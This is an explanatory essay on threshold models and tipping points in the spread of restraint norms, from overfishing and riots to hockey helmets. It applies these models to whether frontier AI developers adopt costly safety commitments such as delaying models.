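# Critical mass and tipping points in the spread of restraint norms

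## Restraint norms and the idea of a critical mass

A restraint norm is a shared expectation that the members of a group will hold back from something that would benefit them individually. In a queue, for example, anyone could save several minutes by walking to the front, but most people wait because they expect everyone else to wait and know that everyone else expects it of them. According to a theory in economics and sociology, each person who starts to follow a norm makes it a little easier for the next person to do so. Once the number of followers passes a certain point, called the critical mass, the norm spreads without further encouragement.

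The AI industry has a possible norm of the same kind. A company can earn money by releasing a powerful new model at once, but some people argue that it should wait if the safeguards are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, calls this an if-then commitment. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place, and the company delays the model until they are. His example is a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and has encouraged companies to adopt it, so he writes as an advocate.

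Not every shared behavior is a norm. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri notes in *The Rules We Live By* (2006) that she brushes her teeth whether or not she expects anyone else to. On her definition, a social norm exists in a population when enough people know a rule and prefer to follow it if they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to. Some people also need to believe that others may punish or reward them. Without these beliefs, people no longer prefer to conform. A norm can therefore exist before anyone obeys it, since a group may be full of people who would show restraint if they thought the others would. People also differ over how many others count as enough. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must become adopters, or followers of the new norm, before that person does.

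### Three payoff tables

How hard it is to start a norm depends on what a person gains or loses by following it while others do not. Game theorists show this in tables. Each cell below gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row, then the payoff to the player who chooses the column. Higher numbers are better.

A convention is a behavior that each person prefers to follow as long as the others follow it. The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic analysis in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of driving on the right in the United States. Everyone there does it, but unlike eating and sleeping, which everyone also does, it could easily have been otherwise. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) presents Lewis's basic game, in which two players get 1 each if their choices match and nothing otherwise.

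| | Driver B keeps left | Driver B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Driver A keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Driver A keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Once both drivers keep right, neither has any reason to do otherwise, so the rule largely enforces itself. It is hard to change because a driver who switches sides alone gets hurt. Keeping right is not a restraint norm, though, because nobody gives anything up by doing it.

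Overfishing, by contrast, is a social dilemma, in which each boat gains by not restraining its catch, whatever the others do, yet all are better off if all restrain theirs. The next table uses Bicchieri's numbers for the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game of this type, for two boats on one fishing ground.

| | Boat B holds back | Boat B fishes hard |
|---|---|---|
| Boat A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
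| Boat A fishes hard | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If boat B holds back, boat A earns 3 by holding back and 4 by fishing hard. If B fishes hard, A earns 0 by holding back and 1 by fishing hard. Either way A does better by fishing hard, and so does B, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. A boat that holds back to set a good example earns 0 and gives its rival the best payoff in the table. Adding more boats with the same incentives does not help, because each still gains a point by fishing hard however many others hold back.

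Real fisheries often look like this. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) classed 37.6% of fish stocks as overfished in its 2026 assessment, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026), and an FAO official, Barange, told the outlet that poor management was a bigger cause than illegal fishing. In its response to the assessment, the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies fisheries, similarly observed that fisheries under effective management tend to have healthy stocks (MSC, 2026). This is only a correlation, and the FAO also found that managers do better with large, productive stocks than with low-value ones, so the well-run fisheries may have been easier to manage to begin with. Still, the correlation fits the idea that a dilemma can change when someone changes the payoffs.

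The last table does that. Suppose a boat that fishes hard while the other holds back now loses 2 points, because buyers drop it or the rest of the harbor shuns its crew. Its payoff falls from 4 to 2, and nothing else in the table changes.

| | Boat B holds back | Boat B fishes hard |
|---|---|---|
| Boat A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Boat A fishes hard | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too, getting 3 instead of 2. If B fishes hard, A should still fish hard. So there are two stable outcomes, as there are on the road. Bicchieri argues that social norms in general turn mixed-motive games into coordination games, provided each player expects enough others to comply. When that expectation fails, people go back to the original game. Bicchieri and Sontuoso build the same idea into their definition in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, where a social norm is a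 regularity that emerges in a social dilemma.

The comparison with driving is imperfect because left and right are equally good, while two restrained boats do three times as well as two greedy ones. Restraint is also the riskier choice, since a boat that holds back alone still earns nothing. The penalty in the table depends on other people's restraint, because nobody shuns anyone in a harbor where everyone overfishes. If a coast guard instead fined every overfishing boat 2 points, whatever the others did, holding back would always earn more (3 against 2, or 0 against −1), and nobody would have to wait for anyone else. Much of the interest in tipping points comes from places without this kind of outside enforcement.

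### Tipping point, critical mass and cascade

Suppose many boats share that harbor and meet in pairs at random. Let *p* be the share of boats that hold back and *k* the penalty. A boat that holds back earns 3*p* on average. A boat that fishes hard earns an average of (4 − *k*)*p* from meetings with restrained boats plus (1 − *p*) from meetings with greedy ones. Holding back therefore pays better when *kp* > 1, or *p* > 1/*k*. With a penalty of 2, restraint pays better once more than half the boats practice it, and with a penalty of 4, once more than a quarter do. With a penalty of 1 or less, restraint never pays better.

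The value 1/*k* is this harbor's tipping point. Above that level, adoption keeps growing by itself, and below it, adoption falls back. The critical mass is the number of adopters needed to pass the tipping point, which is 21 in a harbor of 40 boats with a penalty of 2. If 15 skippers start holding back, they lose money against the rest and presumably give up, but if 21 do, the other 19 have a reason to join them.

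These boats are all alike, so they all have the same threshold. When thresholds differ, actors can adopt one at a time in a cascade, where each adoption meets the next actor's threshold. Heal and Kunreuther (2010) give an example with ten players, numbered 1 to 10. A player who sticks with the old behavior earns 0.91 times their number, and a player who switches earns one point for every other player who has switched. If nobody has switched, nobody wants to. But if player 10 switches anyway, player 1 sees one switcher and switches too, because 1 is more than 0.91. Player 2 then sees two switchers and follows, because 2 is more than 1.82, and so on up to player 9.

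No other single player can start this, and player 10 has the least to gain. By switching, she gives up a certain 9.1 for a payoff that reaches 9 only when all the others have followed. If she later changes her mind, player 9 gets 8 by sticking with the switch and 8.19 by going back, and the process unravels in the reverse order. The numbers are contrived, but a norm may depend on the participant who finds it least attractive.

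Tipping can also lead a group to an outcome that few of its members would have chosen. The development economist William Easterly, in NYU DRI's *The Tipping Point* (2009), imagines a society in which education is worth having only if many other people have it. If the share of educated people falls below the tipping point, some people stop studying, which lowers the return on education for the rest, and a well-educated country could become a poorly educated one.

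"Tipping point" first meant the point at which an object, such as a railcar, falls over. Its popular figurative use comes from the racial politics of American housing. Merriam-Webster's *The Racist Origins of 'Tipping Point'* dates that use to the late 1950s, when writers applied the phrase to the share of black families at which white families abandoned a neighborhood. Morton Grodzins had written of a "tip point" in *Scientific American* in 1957. The economist Thomas Schelling turned the observation into formal models in 1971 and 1972, and the economist Brian Krauth's *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* traces the idea from there. In 1973 Schelling drew curves for the payoffs to yes-or-no choices that affect other people, and by 1978 he was applying the idea to bank runs, applause, jaywalking and daylight saving time. Also in 1978, the sociologist Granovetter's *Threshold Models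 of Collective Behavior* extended Schelling's thresholds for leaving a neighborhood to any two-way choice whose advantages and disadvantages depend on how many others make it, with a riot as the running example.

Researchers still dispute how well the theory describes neighborhoods, the original example of a tipping point. Card, Mas and Rothstein, in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, used US census data from 1970 to 2000 and found sudden breaks in white population flows in most cities, at minority shares between 5% and 20%. Easterly (2009), in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence*, tested the predictions of Schelling's model on census data from the same decades and concluded that it largely fails. Both could be right, since white families could start leaving at a much higher rate without the complete flight that the model predicts.

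### A few AI developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. There are only a few, and they compete closely enough that business one turns away can go to another. The theory is awkward to apply to such a small group. If there are five developers, each one that adopts a norm raises the share following it by 20 percentage points, whereas each boat in a harbor of 40 raises it only slightly. A great deal also depends on which developer adopts the norm.

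Their safety commitments also differ in cost. Three kinds come up again and again, and the table puts the cheapest first.

| Commitment | What the developer gives up | How far the cost depends on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a frontier safety policy (rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards) | Staff time, and some freedom to change course without criticism | Little |
| Admitting outside evaluators | Control over who sees an unreleased model and what they find, and perhaps some time before launch | Somewhat: one company's flaws come to light while its rivals' stay hidden |
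| Delaying a model | Revenue, customers and possibly its lead | Heavily: a delay costs far less if the others wait too |

The order is a judgment about how much each promise takes away from a company, and individual firms could rank them differently. A developer with nothing ready to release loses nothing by "delaying", but might find an evaluator's visit deeply embarrassing. For most companies most of the time, though, publishing a document takes less from a company than an inspection does, and an inspection takes less than losing a quarter. Publishing is also the step closest to a convention, because a company may look odd without a policy once its rivals have one, while delay is closest to the situation in the overfishing table.

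The documents complicate the ranking because the harder promise, to stop work, appears inside the easier one, to have a policy. Karnofsky reported in 2024 that sixteen companies had said they would have policies of this kind in time for a summit in France in 2025, and that three developers (Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic) had already published fairly detailed ones. All three policies provided for stopping work in some circumstances, but the strength of the commitment varied. Anthropic committed to pausing deployment and development as needed. Google DeepMind said it would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols", which gave it an alternative to pausing.

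Karnofsky sees an advantage in letting people who disagree about the danger sign the same text. Someone who thinks the dangerous capability is far off can expect the commitment to require little beyond running tests. This makes signatures easier to collect, but the number collected before that capability appears may be a poor guide to how many companies would hold back a finished, profitable model.

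He also hopes for a "race to the top", in which developers compete over the quality of their safeguards. He expects the commitments to move AI companies out of the plain dilemma described above and into the game where restraint is the better choice if others practice it too. He starts by supposing that powerful models can be developed and released only with strong safeguards in place. His conclusion would follow easily enough if a regulator enforced that condition, but when companies act voluntarily, he is assuming the norm that somebody first has to establish.

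The first developer to commit may bring the others with it, as player 10 does, or it may end up like the boat that holds back alone. The dates of adoption aren't enough to show which happened, because companies may adopt the same policy one after another in response to the same summit deadline, regulator or bad news, without the first adopter having influenced the others. A pivotal adopter is one without whom the final level of adoption among the others would have been lower.

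Restraint is also hard to observe. Bicchieri notes that when a norm forbids an action, observers usually see only that the action does not happen, and they cannot tell whether the norm is the reason unless they find out what people believe and expect. A company may withhold a model because its safeguards are not ready, or because the model is not very good. The same problem arises when pledges closely follow one another, as with the 2026 pledges about slowing AI development. To conclude that the first company's pledge led to the second's, one would need to know what the second company had already planned and whether it kept its pledge once doing so required a sacrifice.

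## How a threshold model turns individual choices into a group outcome

A threshold model uses the thresholds of a group's members to calculate how many of them will eventually adopt a behavior. In Granovetter's example, joining a riot gets less risky as the riot grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one person, so someone who would never start a riot may join a large one. Rioting is nearly the opposite of restraint, but the same arithmetic applies to his other examples, such as going on strike, using birth control and walking out of a boring lecture.

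### One hundred people in a square

Suppose 100 people are standing in a square. One of them has a threshold of 0 and will riot whatever the others do. One has a threshold of 1, one has a threshold of 2, and so on up to a person who will join only after 99 others. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, the person with threshold 2 sees two and joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

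If a second person with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, someone still breaks the window, but nobody joins in, because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters first. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the number of rioters falls from 100 to 1.

Granovetter imagines how newspapers would report on two crowds that differ in only one member. They would describe one as a crowd of radicals and the other as a lone troublemaker among respectable bystanders. What a group does is therefore poor evidence of what its members want. If one company in an industry has made a safety commitment and seven have not, the seven may have no interest in it, or each may be waiting for two others to commit first.

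Crowds can also differ by chance. Suppose that 1% of a city's people have each threshold from 0% to 99%, and that crowds of 100 gather at random. Granovetter calculates that 37% of such crowds contain nobody with a threshold of 0 and stay peaceful. Another 14% contain exactly one such person and nobody with a threshold of 1%, so they produce a single rioter. More than half the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, although everyone would riot in a crowd that exactly represented the city.

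A threshold describes only what someone would do, which may differ from what they approve of. Granovetter cites the sociologist David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom neither thought breaking the law was right nor particularly wanted to do it. They joined in because they would have lost status by holding back after the others had started. Companies could likewise adopt a safety policy they do not believe in to avoid losing status, and an observer counting adopters could not tell them from companies that do.

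### The rule and the diagonal

Granovetter's rule works for any set of thresholds. Let *r*(*t*) be the share of the group that has adopted at time *t*, and let *F*(*x*) be the share whose threshold is *x* or less. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]

If 60% of the crowd is rioting now, the rioters in the next round will be the people with thresholds of 60% or less. The process stops when the next round's share, *F*(*r*), equals the current share, *r*.

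On a graph of *F* against the current level of adoption, a 45-degree diagonal marks where the next level equals the current one. Adoption grows in the next round where the curve is above the diagonal and shrinks where it is below. A cascade that starts from zero grows until it reaches the first point where the curve meets the diagonal. In the square with one person missing, that point is a single rioter.

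Only some crossings are stable. The lecture notes *Threshold Models* (2009) give an example in which thresholds are spread evenly between 10% and 60%. Between those values *F*(*x*) = 2(*x* − 0.1), so the curve crosses the diagonal at 20%. If 25% of people adopt, 30% adopt in the next round, followed by 40%, 60% and 100%. If only 15% adopt, the share drops to 10% and then to zero.

The slope of the curve explains this. At the 20% crossing the slope is 2, so a group that is 5 points above the crossing is 10 points above it after one round and 20 after two. Any crossing with a slope above 1 is unstable in this way, while at a crossing with a slope below 1 the gap shrinks each round and the group returns to the crossing. The unstable crossing is the tipping point, and adoption can settle at the stable crossings on either side. The harbor of identical boats is an extreme case because everyone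 there has the same threshold, so the curve jumps from 0 to 100% at that point.

When thresholds are shares of the group, the outcome also depends on who counts as a member. In another example from *Threshold Models*, a quarter of the group will always take part, an eighth never will, and participation settles at two-thirds. If a leader expels the eighth who never take part, the same participants make up 76% of the smaller group. People who were waiting for a higher share then join, and participation rises to 100%. If AI companies care about what share of frontier developers has signed a commitment, much may depend on which firms they count.

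Granovetter considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 25, and varied only the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds are spread. As the spread grows from zero, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six. At a standard deviation of about 12.2 it jumps to nearly 100, and as the spread widens further it gradually declines towards 50.

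When the spread is narrow, nearly everyone's threshold is close to 25, and too few people have thresholds low enough to bring the number of rioters up to 25. The curve crosses the diagonal early and the riot stalls. As the spread widens, more people have very low thresholds, and at a spread of 12.2 the curve just touches the diagonal near six rioters. At a slightly wider spread, the curve stays above the diagonal there, and the riot grows until almost everyone has joined. Around this point, making some people more willing to join and others equally less willing could turn a riot of six into a riot of nearly 100. Granovetter explained the jump mathematically but saw no obvious sociological reason for it.

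### Eight companies

The same arithmetic works for eight companies deciding whether to adopt a safety commitment. The thresholds below are invented, and each is the number of other companies that must adopt the commitment before a given company will.

| List | Thresholds | Final number of adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 8 |
| Narrow gap | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1 |
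| Wide gap | 0, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, never | 1 |

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives a quick way to check such lists. Everyone adopts if, for every number *L* from zero to one less than the size of the group, more than *L* members have a threshold of *L* or less. Otherwise adoption stops at the smallest *L* for which this is not true. In the unbroken list, the number of members with a threshold of *L* or less is always *L* + 1. In the other two lists, only one company has a threshold of 1 or less, so adoption stops at one company.

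In the narrow-gap list, one extra unconditional adopter is enough to get all eight companies to adopt. If any one of the seven waiting companies commits regardless of what the others do, there are two adopters. This satisfies at least one company with a threshold of 2, and the rest then follow. The extra adopter's only burden is adopting early, because it ends up with seven others and no company needs more than that.

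In the wide-gap list, one extra adopter leads no other company to adopt, because it brings the total to two and the next companies in line need three. Two extra adopters can lead to many more adoptions or none, depending on which companies they are.

| Two companies that commit regardless | Companies that follow | Final number of adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds 3 and 3 | None | 3 |
| Thresholds 3 and 5 | Thresholds 3 and 4 | 5 |
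| Thresholds 6 and 7 | Thresholds 3, 3, 4 and 5 | 7 |
| Threshold 3 and "never" | Thresholds 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 | 8 |

The two companies with threshold 3 are the easiest to persuade, but their commitment brings in no one else. With the unconditional adopter they make three, and the next company needs four. If the companies with thresholds 6 and 7 commit instead, there are also three adopters, which is enough for the two companies with threshold 3 to join. That makes five, so the companies with thresholds 4 and 5 join too, for a total of seven. For every possible pair in this list, the final number of adopters equals the higher of the two thresholds, or eight if the pair includes the company that would otherwise never adopt.

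A commitment from a reluctant company can therefore add more than one from a willing company. The willing company would probably have joined anyway once a few others had, so its early promise does little except speed up the process, while the reluctant company would otherwise have joined last or not at all. This is a problem for organizers of voluntary agreements, who naturally start with the companies that say yes.

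In the wide-gap list, the company with threshold 7 ends up with only six others, so by its own reckoning it is worse off even after the cascade has finished. If it later withdrew, the company with threshold 6 would have only five others, giving it a reason to leave too, and the rest could then drop out in turn until only the unconditional adopter remained. Keeping all seven adopters therefore depends on the reluctant company continuing to act against its own preferences, which no company has to do in the narrow-gap list.

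### What companies can see of one another

In these examples everyone sees every adoption and gives each one the same weight. Granovetter relaxed this by supposing that people give friends twice as much weight as strangers. Someone with a threshold of 50% would not normally join a crowd of 100 in which 48 are rioting. But if he has 20 friends there and 15 of them are rioting, counting each friend twice gives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and he joins. In computer simulations, adding these friendships usually prevented the full riot of 100, most often leaving a single rioter, because it changed the order in which people were ready to act. Friendships had much less effect on the riot that had stalled at one person without them, which rarely grew beyond five or ten.

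People may also hide what they want. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) tried to explain why some revolutions surprise everybody but seem inevitable afterwards. In his model, people choose which side to support in public by weighing their reputation against their integrity. Supporting a side improves their reputation with that side, which matters more the larger the side is, but saying something they don't believe compromises their integrity. When the opposition looks small, even people who strongly dislike the government keep quiet. If the opposition starts to look bigger, those with the strongest private objections change sides first, which makes it look bigger still and draws in people with milder objections. A minor event can start this process, and neither the government nor the opposition can foresee it because people hid their private opinions from both.

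His main example is Iran. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fell, a CIA study judged the Shah's position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest. As late as that December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country to take him in when his French visa ran out. This is good evidence that people were surprised, but weaker evidence that hidden opinions were the cause. Ordinary bad forecasting would also produce surprise, and nobody had a reliable measure of what Iranians privately thought.

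If Kuran is right, seven companies could all stay silent about a proposed pause even though several of them want one. An executive may think the industry is moving too fast but say nothing because investors and recruits prefer confidence. Conversely, once most companies publicly support a safety norm, some will support it only for appearances, and they will be the first to abandon it if support begins to look weak.

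Even accurate knowledge of what others want may not be enough to make people act. In *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, Chwe (1999) considers people who will act only if they are certain that enough others will. The threshold includes the person herself, so someone with a threshold of 3 needs at least two others to act with her. In one example, four people all have a threshold of 3, and each knows the thresholds of those she talks to.

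Suppose first that the four talk around a square, so that each talks to two neighbors but not to the person opposite. Nobody acts, even though everyone knows of three people, including herself, who would act in a group of three. Person 1 doesn't know what person 3, opposite her, wants, so she has to allow that person 3 might never act. In that case, person 2, who talks to persons 1 and 3 but not to person 4, would know of only two willing people and would stay home. So person 1 can't count on person 2 or, by the same reasoning, on person 4.

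Now suppose that three of the four all talk to one another, and the fourth talks to only one of them. Nobody's threshold has changed and there are still four conversations, but the three act together because their willingness is common knowledge among them. This means that each of them knows the other two are willing, knows that the others know this about the group, and so on.

With common knowledge, all the companies on the narrow-gap list could adopt. The two with threshold 2 could meet with the one that adopts unconditionally, and once all three know where the others stand, the two can adopt together. Each then has the two other adopters it required, and the remaining five follow in turn. No company has to take a loss first, as the extra unconditional adopter did. Chwe (1996) concludes more generally that the classic "bandwagon" models overstate how fragile collective action is. In Granovetter's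 square, people can see who has acted but can't make arrangements with those still waiting, which is much of the reason a single missing person can matter so much.

Talking doesn't help the companies in the wide-gap list, because no group of two or more would satisfy all its own members. The unconditional adopter and the two companies with threshold 3 make a group of three. Each company in it has two others, but the two with threshold 3 need three. Adding the company with threshold 4 satisfies them, but the newcomer has three others and needs four. The same shortfall occurs at every size up to eight. Not all of the companies want universal adoption even if it is guaranteed, so the problem isn't a failure to coordinate. Adoption can spread only if a company commits beyond its own interests or something changes the payoffs that determine the thresholds.

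Chwe's approach assumes that people report their thresholds honestly, but companies negotiating an agreement have reasons to misreport them. A firm that would sign after two others might claim to need five, hoping its rivals will go first.

### Behavior that needs several contacts

So far each person has responded to the total number of adopters, but in many settings people respond to the few others they know. The network of contacts then affects how far a behavior can spread. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, distinguish simple from complex contagions. In a simple contagion one source is enough, as when someone catches a cold or hears the score of a soccer match. In a complex contagion a person needs exposure to at least two different sources before adopting, and repeated exposure to one enthusiast isn't enough.

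They suggest several reasons people may want more than one source. The behavior may be less of a burden once others have taken it up, or it may seem unproven until several people they know have tried it, as when doctors were reluctant to adopt medical innovations until they saw colleagues using them. A behavior may also look illegitimate if only one person does it, and crowds can build excitement that no single person could transmit. At least the first three reasons could apply to a safety commitment that is burdensome, untested and slightly embarrassing to make alone.

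A single tie between two distant groups, such as a villager's cousin in the city, spreads news well because one messenger is enough, but it can't spread a behavior that people adopt only after exposure to two sources. Centola and Macy found in formal models that long ties can slow the spread of a behavior as thresholds rise, and that wide bridges, meaning several overlapping connections between one group and the next, help it spread. *Complex contagions* (2022), a later chapter on the subject, notes that people on social media form wide bridges across long distances.

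Chwe seems to have found the opposite. In his simulations, close-knit links work best when thresholds are low, and scattered links when thresholds are high. This is probably because Chwe's people care about the number taking part in the whole group, so those with high thresholds need news from far away. Centola and Macy's people care about their own contacts, so distant adopters have little influence on them unless several are contacts. A handful of AI developers who follow each other's announcements closely are more like Chwe's people. Companies in different countries with few dealings between them may be more like Centola and Macy's, since one friendly contact could pass on the text of a policy without convincing anyone that the company that wrote it would keep to it.

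### A little randomness

*Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) also qualifies Centola and Macy's result. If people sometimes adopt with fewer adopting contacts than their threshold requires, long ties speed up the spread, so someone who wants a behavior to spread should create more of them. Presumably an occasional early adopter at the far end of a long tie is enough to start a new cluster.

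Macy and Anna Evtushenko later added the same kind of noise to Granovetter's own model. In the original, people always act once their threshold is met and never before. Macy and Evtushenko instead gave each person a probability of taking part, which was 50% when the share of participants equaled the person's threshold, fell towards zero below it and rose towards 100% above it. People could also drop out after joining. On average, they departed from the original rule about 3% of the time.

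In Macy and Evtushenko's simulations, adding a little randomness to individual choices made the group outcome more predictable. They drew 100 random crowds of 100 people from Granovetter's critical case, with a mean threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. Under the strict rule, a quarter of the crowds reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. The standard deviation across crowds was 42 percentage points, so the average was a poor guide to any particular crowd. With the added randomness, the crowds converged on full participation within about 25 rounds, because when a cascade reached a gap in the thresholds, someone eventually joined early and the cascade continued. Randomness also started some cascades in crowds that had too few people willing to go first, and it never stopped a cascade that would otherwise have succeeded.

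The effect depended heavily on group size. In groups of 1,000, everyone joined within ten rounds. In groups of ten, the standard deviation after 100 rounds was 21 percentage points with randomness, little better than the 27 without it. Small groups are more likely to have large gaps in their thresholds, and they contain fewer people who might join before their threshold is met. Each person is also a larger share of a small group. In a crowd of 100, a person who is one short of their threshold is one percentage point short, and on Macy and Evtushenko's formula has a 45% chance of joining anyway in any given round. In a group of eight, a company that is one short is 12.5 points short, and its chance is about 8%. If it is two short, as in the wide-gap list, its chance is under 1%.

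These percentages depend on the amount of randomness that Macy and Evtushenko chose, and it is unclear what a "round" would correspond to for a company that revises its safety policy once a year. But the comparison suggests that a large population will often get past a missing adopter by chance, while a group of eight companies usually won't. Who is in the group, especially whether its few potential leaders are present, matters more when the group is small.

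### Thresholds that nobody has measured

Every example above uses made-up thresholds. Granovetter acknowledged that researchers can seldom measure a threshold with confidence before the event, because it is a disposition to act in circumstances that may never arise. He compared a threshold with the demand curve in economics, which gives the amount a buyer would purchase at every possible price, although economists observe purchases at only a few of those prices.

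He suggested inferring thresholds from the order in which people adopt. If a woman in a village is the sixth to use birth control, her threshold was presumably five. On its own this is circular, because the thresholds come from the outcome they are meant to explain. The method becomes useful when researchers find which characteristics go with low or high thresholds in some villages and use them to predict what will happen in others.

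David Dozier tested the threshold model in 1977 with records from 23 Korean villages, which gave the month when each woman first adopted family planning between 1964 and 1973. He fitted equations for individual thresholds on 18 villages and used them to predict the outcome in the other five. When the equations explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the threshold model did worse than ordinary statistical prediction. When they explained more than half, it did far better, and many of its predictions were close to 100% accurate. Granovetter, who reported these results, warned that they were not true forecasts, because some of the characteristics in the equations could not have been measured before the period began and were closely tied to the thresholds themselves.

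The order of adoption can also be misleading when people aren't responding to one another. Granovetter borrows an example from Max Weber, in which people on a street put up their umbrellas at the start of a shower. Some are quicker than others, and an observer who knew nothing about rain could mistakenly infer each person's threshold from the sequence. Companies that publish safety policies in the months around a summit may likewise be responding to the summit rather than to one another. A threshold model isn't useful if most members of a group would adopt, or refuse to, regardless of what the others did.

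Frontier developers have no equivalent of the 18 villages, since there is only one such industry and each company adopts a given commitment once. Granovetter also held that thresholds are specific to a situation. If a company was third to publish a safety policy, that is some evidence of its threshold for publishing policies, but very little evidence of how many rivals would have to stop before it delayed a model. Anyone who applies the eight-company lists to real developers therefore has to guess the thresholds, and in the unbroken list, an error of one in a single company's threshold can cut the number of adopters from eight to one.

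## When costly restraint has a tipping point and when it has none

A company's threshold is the number of other adopters at which holding back stops being a loss. Some kinds of restraint have no threshold, because the loss stays the same or grows as more companies adopt it.

### Hockey helmets and two payoff curves

Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) begins with Teddy Green, a Boston Bruins player who had suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick. *Newsweek* reported that players still went without helmets, some because they thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage and others because they feared ridicule. One player admitted that going without one was foolish but said he did it because the others did. He added that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. Another player, Don Awrey, announced after seeing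 Green's injury that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling notes that television viewers in Boston knew he did not wear one.

Schelling's two curves show the payoffs to a person who restrains and to a person who does not, depending on how many others restrain. The vertical distance between the curves is the gain or loss from restraining. If the restraint curve is always lower, nobody wants to restrain, however many others do. If it starts lower and then crosses the other curve, the crossing is a tipping point.

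When people differ, each has a separate pair of curves, and the point where a person's curves cross is that person's threshold. Schelling counted how many people would prefer restraint at each level of adoption and compared the count with a 45-degree line, five years before Granovetter published his riot example. He also pointed out that the count leaves out how much each person gains or loses, so it cannot show whether the group is better off at the end.

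### An example with numbers

Suppose that restraint costs a company *c* = 4 and gives every company, including itself, a benefit of *b* = 1. The benefit might be a lower chance of an accident that would damage the whole industry. If *n* others restrain, a company that joins them gets (*n* + 1)*b* − *c*, and a company that stays out gets *nb*. The gain from restraining is the difference between the two:

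*b* − *c* = 1 − 4 = −3

The number of others restraining, *n*, cancels out. A company choosing alone gets −3 if it restrains and 0 if it does not. If seven others already restrain, it gets 4 by joining them and 7 by staying out. Every company is much better off in the second situation, but a company still gets 3 more by staying out. As in the fishery without a penalty, restraint here has no tipping point.

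Suppose that restrainers make things harder for those who don't restrain. Job candidates may turn down a reckless company if a careful one is hiring, customers may switch, and countries inside a treaty may limit trade with those outside it, as members of the ozone treaty did. If each restrainer lowers each non-restrainer's payoff by *s* = 1, the gain from restraining becomes *b* − *c* + *sn*, or −3 + *n*. It is zero when three others restrain and positive when four or more do.

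Racing may also become more profitable when others hold back. A company that keeps going can pick up the customers its rivals turn away, or reach a breakthrough before them. Let *g* be this prize for each company that restrains. The gain from restraining is now

*b* − *c* + (*s* − *g*)*n*

If *g* is 0.5, the crossing moves from three others to six. If *g* is 1, the prize cancels the penalty and the crossing disappears.

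| Others restraining | No penalty or prize | *s* = 1 | *s* = 1, *g* = 0.5 | *s* = 1, *g* = 1 | *s* = 1, *g* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | −1.5 | −3 | −4.5 |
| 6 | −3 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| 7 | −3 | 4 | 0.5 | −3 | −6.5 |

Restraint becomes more attractive as more others adopt it if *s* is larger than *g* (a strategic complement), and less attractive if *g* is larger (a strategic substitute). If restraint loses money for a company acting alone, a tipping point exists only when *s* exceeds *g*, and it lies at *n* = (*c* − *b*)/(*s* − *g*).

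In whaling, one of Schelling's examples, restraint can be a substitute, because the more other ships limit their catch, the more whales a ship takes by staying outside the agreement. Sharing the cost of a lighthouse equally works the other way, because each new member makes membership cheaper.

Whether restraint can tip also depends on the size of the group. With *g* = 0.5 a company needs six others to restrain, which is possible in an industry of eight companies but not in an industry of five. Schelling calls the smaller case a "truncated dual equilibrium", because the payoffs would support full restraint in a larger group but this one has too few members. This assumes that a company responds to the number of restrainers. If it responded to their share of the industry, five companies could tip as easily as eight.

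If companies have different costs, the formula also produces threshold lists like the earlier ones for eight companies. With costs of 1 through 8, *b* = 1, *s* = 1 and no prize for racing, the thresholds are 0 through 7. This is the unbroken list, so all eight adopt. A prize of only *g* = 0.1 stops this. The company with a cost of 2 would now lose 0.1 by following a single adopter, so it waits for a second, and only the company with a cost of 1 adopts.

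Early adopters can also make restraint cheaper for those who come later. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Social Reinforcement*, give the example of unleaded gasoline. The United States adopted it first and paid the fixed costs of redesigning engines and refineries, which made adoption easier elsewhere. Germany adopted it before Italy, and Italian areas that depended on German motorists sold it before the law required it. Similarly, Mercedes-Benz first installed air bags in a small number of cars at a very high cost, and mass production later brought the price down. If each adopter lowers the cost of restraint by *h*, the gain becomes *b* − *c* + (*s* + *h* − *g*)*n*. With *s* and *g* both at 1, an *h* of 0.5 brings back a tipping point at six other adopters.

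Competition between companies contributes to both *g* and *h*. When rivals delay their products, a company that races wins more customers, and a company that waits loses fewer. Whether a company has more or less reason to delay when its rivals do depends on which effect is larger. Competition therefore does not always turn restraint into a substitute, and the lower cost of waiting is not enough by itself to make a delay easier to adopt.

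### Coalitions that are worth forming but do not hold

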